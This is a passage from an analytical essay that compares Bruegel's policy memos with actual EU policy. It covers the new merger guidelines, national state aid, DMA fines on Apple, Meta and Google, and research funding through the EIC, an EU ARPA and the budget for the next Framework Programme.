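In their January 2025 paper, Grabbe and Zettelmeyer judged these plans against the memos, Draghi's report and a report on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. Because Bruegel was judging the Commission partly against its own advice, the comparison shows where the two agreed but not who was right. Grabbe and Zettelmeyer found much agreement on innovation and the single market, but concluded that the Commission was departing from the memos on mergers and state aid. In the annex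 on competition, Scott Morton, Simone Tagliapietra and Zettelmeyer warned that looser rules for strategic sectors would weaken competition and harm the single market.

Supporters of European champions counter that research, factories and networks need large investments up front, and that American and Chinese companies can spread the cost over bigger home markets. Two medium-sized European firms might together afford investments that neither could afford alone. B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026) points out that Draghi, too, thought Europe lacked companies strong enough to compete with the US and China. Connect Europe, which represents telecoms operators, hopes in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026) that the reform will give companies the confidence to invest. Supporters could also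 object that Scott Morton's test comes too late, because European companies may have little time left to prepare once a regulator can prove that a foreign giant is about to enter.

### The new merger guidelines

The Commission adopted the guidelines on 7 December 2026, after Germany and France pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. Companies can now argue more easily that greater size will benefit competition, and that gains in innovation and investment count even if they take longer to arrive. Ribera insisted that the benefits must be verifiable and reach European consumers (Europa Press, *Europa.- Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones*, 2026). This is close to what Heim proposed in 2019, though again there is no sign that anyone took it from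 Heim.

Scott Morton also got some of what she wanted. For the first time, the guidelines cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's developing product to shut it down. She had also asked the Commission to consider whether a merger would leave Europe more exposed to shortages, and the guidelines recognise resilience. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), one aim of the draft was to tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies.

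The EU therefore did not simply choose champions over competition. The law firm Ashurst noted that the draft kept the existing framework for assessing a merger's benefits while putting more emphasis on them. In *EU merger control reimagined*, another law firm, A&O Shearman, objected to the draft's test of whether customers can do without a supplier's capacity, which it expected to count against mergers in steel and chemicals.

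Consumer groups doubt the premise that bigger companies innovate more. Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, write for the European consumer organisation BEUC that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the margin between price and cost. An average over all mergers is weak evidence about the few that might be allowed only under the new guidelines, but it is a good reason to make companies prove the gains they promise. The first decisions in 2027 will show how much proof the Commission wants.

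### State aid

On state aid, the Commission more clearly went against Bruegel's advice. In June 2025 it adopted a framework that lets national governments subsidise clean energy, cleaner industry and clean-technology factories until the end of 2030. Scott Morton had wanted the money to come from the EU, with conditions that open up markets. National subsidies tend to favour a government's own companies, and rich countries can afford more of them. Germany and France accounted for about three quarters of the aid the Commission had approved under its emergency rules by early 2023.

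Grabbe and Zettelmeyer suggested, plausibly, that the Commission may have settled for national subsidies as second best because the EU has little money of its own for industrial policy. To limit the damage, they proposed a body in which the Commission and governments would set priorities together and approve national proposals.

### The DMA under American pressure

Scott Morton thought slow enforcement would discredit the DMA, because gatekeepers would treat the law as optional and consumers would notice only that their digital services had got worse. The Commission opened its first proceedings in March 2024, and under the act it should aim to reach a decision within 12 months.

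| Company | Decision | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April 2025 | 13 months | €500 million |
| Meta | April 2025 | 13 months | €200 million |
| Google | July 2026 | 28 months | €890 million |

The decisions on Apple and Meta came almost on time, but the one on Google took more than twice as long as it should have. The fines are far below the legal maximum of 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission penalised Google for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers, while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reports that Google got 60 days to comply and that Brussels called its digital laws non-negotiable.

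So the Commission was as firm as Scott Morton had asked, but not as fast. Her fear about consumers also looks justified. In June 2026, the headline of Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) described the law's record as fines, delayed features and unclear benefits. Apple, for instance, brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch and blamed the DMA for the delay. A company can use such delays to turn its customers against the law, but those customers still go without the features in the meantime.

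She had also urged the commissioner to work with other governments, so that platforms could not play them off against each other. The UK and Japan now have comparable laws. The US government, whose cooperation would matter most, is instead taking the companies' side.

### Opening platforms without weakening them

In the same book, Martens is less hopeful about the DMA. Many platforms have network effects, meaning that each additional user makes the service more useful to the others. Martens warns that weakening these effects when Europe has no alternatives "would only reduce welfare for EU citizens". He also doubts that profits taken from gatekeepers would turn into European investment. Scott Morton, by contrast, wants the law enforced fast, whether or not European alternatives exist.

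On the DMA, the two views are mostly compatible, because the EU can open a platform without breaking up its user base. In her brief, Scott Morton suggests a company like Apple could keep checking apps for its phones while any app store could sell the approved ones. Developers would still write for one popular system, and stores would compete on price and service. Martens wanted gatekeepers to share data on how people and businesses interact across the whole platform, not only the data each business generates itself. He thought this would keep the benefits of network effects and reduce the harm. The Google decision also concerns fair access and does not divide Google's users.

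They differ more on what would follow. Scott Morton hoped that businesses with secure access to a platform would grow into challengers for the next generation of platforms. In his January 2025 annex, Martens expected American companies to keep their lead even if the EU reduced their monopoly profits, and he thought closer collaboration with the US would benefit both sides.

The conflict is sharpest over start-ups. Martens thinks working with a large American company is often a European start-up's best way to grow, and such a partnership can end in a sale. Scott Morton wants the Commission to review these sales, but if it blocks too many, investors may be less willing to fund the next start-up. The new guidelines include an "innovation shield" meant to address this concern by giving legal certainty to some deals involving small innovative companies. If the shield also covers purchases by dominant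 platforms, it could reopen the gap she wanted to close.

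## The research memos: the same advice on innovation funding, given twice

Unlike the competition commissioner, the research commissioner can give start-ups money. It comes from the Framework Programme, the EU's seven-year research budget, called Horizon Europe for 2021–2027. Reinhilde Veugelers, an economist at KU Leuven in Belgium and a senior fellow at Bruegel, wrote the research memo in both books. The digital and competition memos each had a new author in 2024, so only hers show how one person's advice changed over five years.

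Most of the advice stayed the same. In her 2019 memo, Veugelers wrote that Europe was good at science but bad at turning it into successful companies. Her *Memo to the commissioner responsible for research and innovation* (2024) repeats this diagnosis, with worse figures.

### Europe's missing companies

| 2022 | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research financed by government, share of GDP | 0.66% | 0.6% | 0.46% |
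| Research financed by business, share of GDP | 1.22% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of large companies' research spending in information technology | 9% | 55% | 18% |
| Share of large companies' research spending in health | 17% | 52% | 6% |
| Share of large companies' research spending in cars | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| Share of the 1% most-cited scientific publications | 19% | 22% | 25% |

Veugelers concludes that the gap in research funding between the EU and the US lies in business. Relative to GDP, public funding for research was slightly higher in the EU, but European companies financed only about half as much as American ones. The difference in business spending had nearly doubled since 2015, from 0.64 to 1.18 percent of GDP.

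Europe lags partly because its big research spenders make cars. Carmakers in all three regions put about 5 percent of their sales into research, while American information technology companies put in more than 12 percent. Europe would therefore lag even if every European carmaker matched its rivals. Europe also has few young companies among its leaders. Of the 31 American health companies in the top tenth of research spenders, 11 are new, while the EU has only one new health company in that group, the vaccine maker BioNTech.

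AI follows the same pattern. Veugelers reports that the EU publishes less AI research than China but still more than the US. She calls the EU "a dwarf" in AI patents, where China leads the US. She gives no figures for publications or patents, and patents are a rough measure because companies can keep their methods secret. But if she is right, the public funding for AI that Marcus requested in 2019 would have addressed the smaller part of the problem.

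The Framework Programme is far too small to close the gap by itself. It spends about €100 billion over seven years, or €14 billion a year. The EU's GDP was about €16 trillion in 2022, so matching American companies would have taken almost €190 billion a year. The programme can make a real difference only if it leads companies to invest more of their own money. That depends on things like capital markets and regulation, which, Veugelers points out, are outside the research commissioner's control.

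Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University, also said the gap was in private spending, according to SwissCore's *Massive investments and end of stovepipes?* (2024). He wanted to change the rules on venture capital and reduce reporting duties, and saw no need for massive public investment. Veugelers agrees about the cause but still thinks public money can help new companies that private investors consider too risky.

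### A grant as a seal of quality

The European Innovation Council (EIC) is the part of Horizon Europe that funds high-risk innovation and start-ups. National governments and other EU bodies already run similar schemes, but Veugelers argued in both memos that the EIC could add value through the reputation it gives the companies it funds. A company that wins a tough competition against applicants from all over Europe shows private investors that experts believe in its technology, so it can raise more money elsewhere.

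The European Research Council (ERC) already has this kind of standing among scientists. It funds researchers who choose their own topics, and an independent council of scientists designs the grants and selects the reviewers. Veugelers wanted the EIC to have a council of technology leaders with the same powers. She knew the ERC model well but was not a neutral judge of it, because she had sat on the ERC's council from 2012 to 2016, as she disclosed in a note to the 2019 memo.

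By the same argument, she wanted the EIC to favour its Pathfinder grants, which pay for early research, over its Accelerator, which funds start-ups closer to the market. Investors find it hard to judge a technology that is still in the laboratory, so a seal of quality helps most then. They can judge for themselves once a company has a product and customers.

The EU did not take this advice. In 2025 the EIC budgeted €262 million for the Pathfinder and €634 million for the Accelerator, according to EUbusiness. The 2027 programme goes further towards late-stage funding. EUbusiness' *€1.8 billion EU research funding to back Europe’s most ambitious innovators* (2026) reports that €1 billion of the total will go to the Scaleup Europe Fund, a privately managed fund for companies that need large sums to grow. The EIC has a board, but it only advises the Commission, which adopts the programme.

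Veugelers's own diagnosis partly supports the EU's choice. If Europe's main problem is that too few young companies become large, it makes sense to fund companies when they try to grow. A seal of quality is little use to a company that investors already believe in but cannot afford to finance. Her argument would be stronger with proof that EIC grants attract private money, but she conceded in 2024 that it was too early for hard evidence of the EIC's success.

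### Moving researchers into companies

Both memos also recommend paying more researchers to move from universities into industry. Researchers take their knowledge and contacts with them, and Veugelers thought such moves could help close the gap between European science and European business. The EU already had a programme for training and exchanging researchers, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, but it spent little on moves into industry. From 2014 to 2020, 54 percent of its budget went to networks for training doctoral students, 4 percent to doctorates done partly in industry, and 1 percent to fellowships in companies.

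In 2024 she added that the EU should direct more of these fellowships to fields such as AI, because companies say they lack the skills to adopt new digital technologies. In its plan for the next programme, the Commission promises a strong focus on cooperation between sectors. But the plan's article on the fellowships does not set a share for moves into industry, so the old pattern could easily continue.

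### Tougher tests for programmes

Veugelers's first recommendation in both years was to judge programmes by their measured effects. She wanted a permanent evaluation unit inside the Commission to replace occasional studies by contractors. In 2024 she added that the unit should publish its data and methods so that outsiders could check the results.

In January 2024 the Commission estimated that every euro spent by the previous Framework Programme produced about five euros of economic benefit. Veugelers called this "generous" and wanted independent researchers to test it. The estimate comes from models of the whole economy, so it depends heavily on what the modellers assume about how research raises productivity. Even if it is right, a commissioner can't use it to decide which parts of the programme to keep, because it is an average across all of them.

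The 2024 memo also proposes a sunset clause that would end programmes that cannot show a unique value or that fail their evaluation, freeing up money for new ones. This is a sensible addition, because the 2019 memo offered many ways to identify failing programmes but no rule for closing them.

The EU has only partly followed this advice. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed the next Framework Programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034. The Commission admits in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the impact assessment "lacked several key elements". The assessment mainly compared ways of organising 14 EU programmes. The Commission's own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, found significant shortcomings and, contrary to its normal practice, gave neither a positive nor a negative verdict. The Commission says it fixed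 the problems in the legislation, but those fixes do not replace evidence on what each programme achieves.

The rules for European Partnerships, in which the EU funds research jointly with companies or governments, include something like a sunset clause. Each partnership would need a plan from the start for phasing out the EU's money. In the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), national governments support this idea and would also stop funding research for the EU's "missions", such as those on cancer and soil health, through Horizon Europe after 2030. But these limits would apply regardless of a project's quality, while Veugelers wanted evaluation to decide which projects end.

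### What an ARPA would do differently

The boldest new idea in the 2024 memo is an EU advanced research projects agency (ARPA), modelled on DARPA, the US defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Veugelers had already worked on the proposal with Bruegel colleagues in a study for the European Parliament.

In an ordinary EU funding call, the Commission publishes a topic, teams send in proposals, and outside experts score them. The winners then carry out an agreed plan, usually over several years. If a project follows its plan but produces nothing useful, nobody has much reason to stop it.

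An ARPA starts with a precise goal. A programme manager funds several competing ways to reach it, checks their progress, drops those that fall behind and gives more money to the most promising. Many projects will fail, so the manager needs freedom to take risks and change plans quickly. Veugelers wanted an independent agency that could recruit people who think like venture capitalists. She also wanted clear, measurable goals, so that managers could have this freedom and still answer for the results.

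She did not think it would need an enormous budget. DARPA spends about $4 billion a year, and she suggested taking part of the money from existing programmes.

Draghi's report, published five days after the memo, proposed turning the EIC itself into a "genuine ARPA-type agency" with powerful programme managers. Veugelers also wanted an ARPA-type agency, but separate from the EIC. An ARPA chooses its goal first, whereas she thought the EIC should fund whatever good ideas entrepreneurs brought to it, with no topics chosen in advance.

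Draghi's version is quicker, since the EIC already exists and has programme managers. The danger is that officials will gradually move money to goals they have chosen and away from ideas that nobody in Brussels thought of. In 2019 Veugelers warned the commissioner to protect open funding from this kind of pressure. Her plan is better on this point, although a new agency could take years to set up.

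### The trial run

The Commission followed Draghi cautiously. In 2026 the EIC began a pilot called Advanced Innovation Challenges, which Science|Business (2025) had described from a draft. In the first stage, each winner gets up to €300,000 to find out whether its idea is feasible. Only these winners can apply for the second stage in 2027, which offers up to €2.5 million to build a prototype and test it in real conditions. The first call drew 709 proposals, according to the EIC's *What is the EIC Advanced Innovation Challenges?*, and the EIC selected 20.

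The second stage has €25 million, enough for ten projects at the maximum amount, so about half of the 20 will have to drop out unless some accept less. Dropping projects between stages is an important feature of an ARPA, but the pilot does it on a tiny scale, with less than 1 percent of DARPA's annual budget for the second stage. With so few projects, the pilot can show whether the procedure works but probably not whether it produces better technology.

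For 2028–2034, the Commission wants to bring more of these methods into the EIC and use a DARPA-style approach for defence start-ups. The governments' text of June 2026 drops the DARPA label from its passage on the EIC but keeps the main mechanism, in which programme managers oversee a range of risky projects and can fund them in stages or stop them. Neither text creates the independent agency that Veugelers proposed.

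### A bigger budget, and who controls it

Under her mission letter of September 2024, Ekaterina Zaharieva was to "work to expand the EIC and ERC" and make funding easier to get, especially for small innovative companies. A month later, a group of 15 experts under Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese research minister, recommended €220 billion for the next Framework Programme. The group also wanted an experimental unit to test new kinds of funding. That unit is closer to Veugelers's ARPA than most of what followed.

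The Commission proposed €175 billion, nearly double the current budget before adjusting for inflation. The EIC's share would more than triple, to €34.5 billion. The proposal lists the Draghi, Letta and Heitor reports as its main outside sources and does not include Bruegel among them, so where it matches the memos, the Commission converged on the same advice later. For example, calls for joint research would normally leave the topic more open. Veugelers had asked for this because narrow calls tend to suit established companies.

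She cared much less about the size of the budget. In 2024 she warned that consultations usually produce demands to spend more on a programme that hardly changes. Research organisations did ask for more money, but they also had a serious objection about control of the budget. Muriel Attané, who leads an association of research and technology organisations, feared that a planned European Competitiveness Fund would "cannibalise" the research budget and replace grants with loans, as Science|Business' *What's on the EU research and innovation policy agenda for autumn 2024?* (2024) reported.

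The Commission answered part of this by keeping research in a separate law with its own budget. But it would plan €68 billion of joint research, about 39 percent of the total, through the Competitiveness Fund's work programmes. This could strengthen the weak link between science and industry that Veugelers complained about, but it could also make research topics depend on the short-term needs of existing industries. In EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), seven university associations asked for each programme to keep its autonomy and for a protected research budget of at least €200 billion.

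Parliament's industry and research committee largely backed the memos' advice on 10 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), it voted for €200 billion and warned against weakening the independence of the ERC and the EIC. It also proposed a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on joint research and help write the calls. That would bring in more outside judgement, as Veugelers wanted, but would not give the EIC a council with real power over its own programme.

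### Open to the world, within limits

When the 2019 memo appeared, the UK was preparing to leave the EU. British scientists produced about 30 percent of the EU's most-cited publications, and Veugelers urged the commissioner to keep the UK in a common research area, even if the financial terms were not ideal. The UK rejoined the Framework Programme as an associated country in January 2024, after three years outside it.

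She also wanted closer ties with China, and in 2024 she still ranked China and the US among the highest priorities for agreements, although both were becoming less open. The EU, however, is moving away from closer ties with China. Under the Commission's proposal, a country such as China could become an associate only if it had democratic institutions, respected human rights and was committed to an open market economy. Other forms of cooperation would remain possible, subject to economic security checks.

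The rules are not yet final. The full Parliament has yet to approve the committee's position, and the governments have left the budget figures blank until they agree on the EU's overall budget for 2028–2034.
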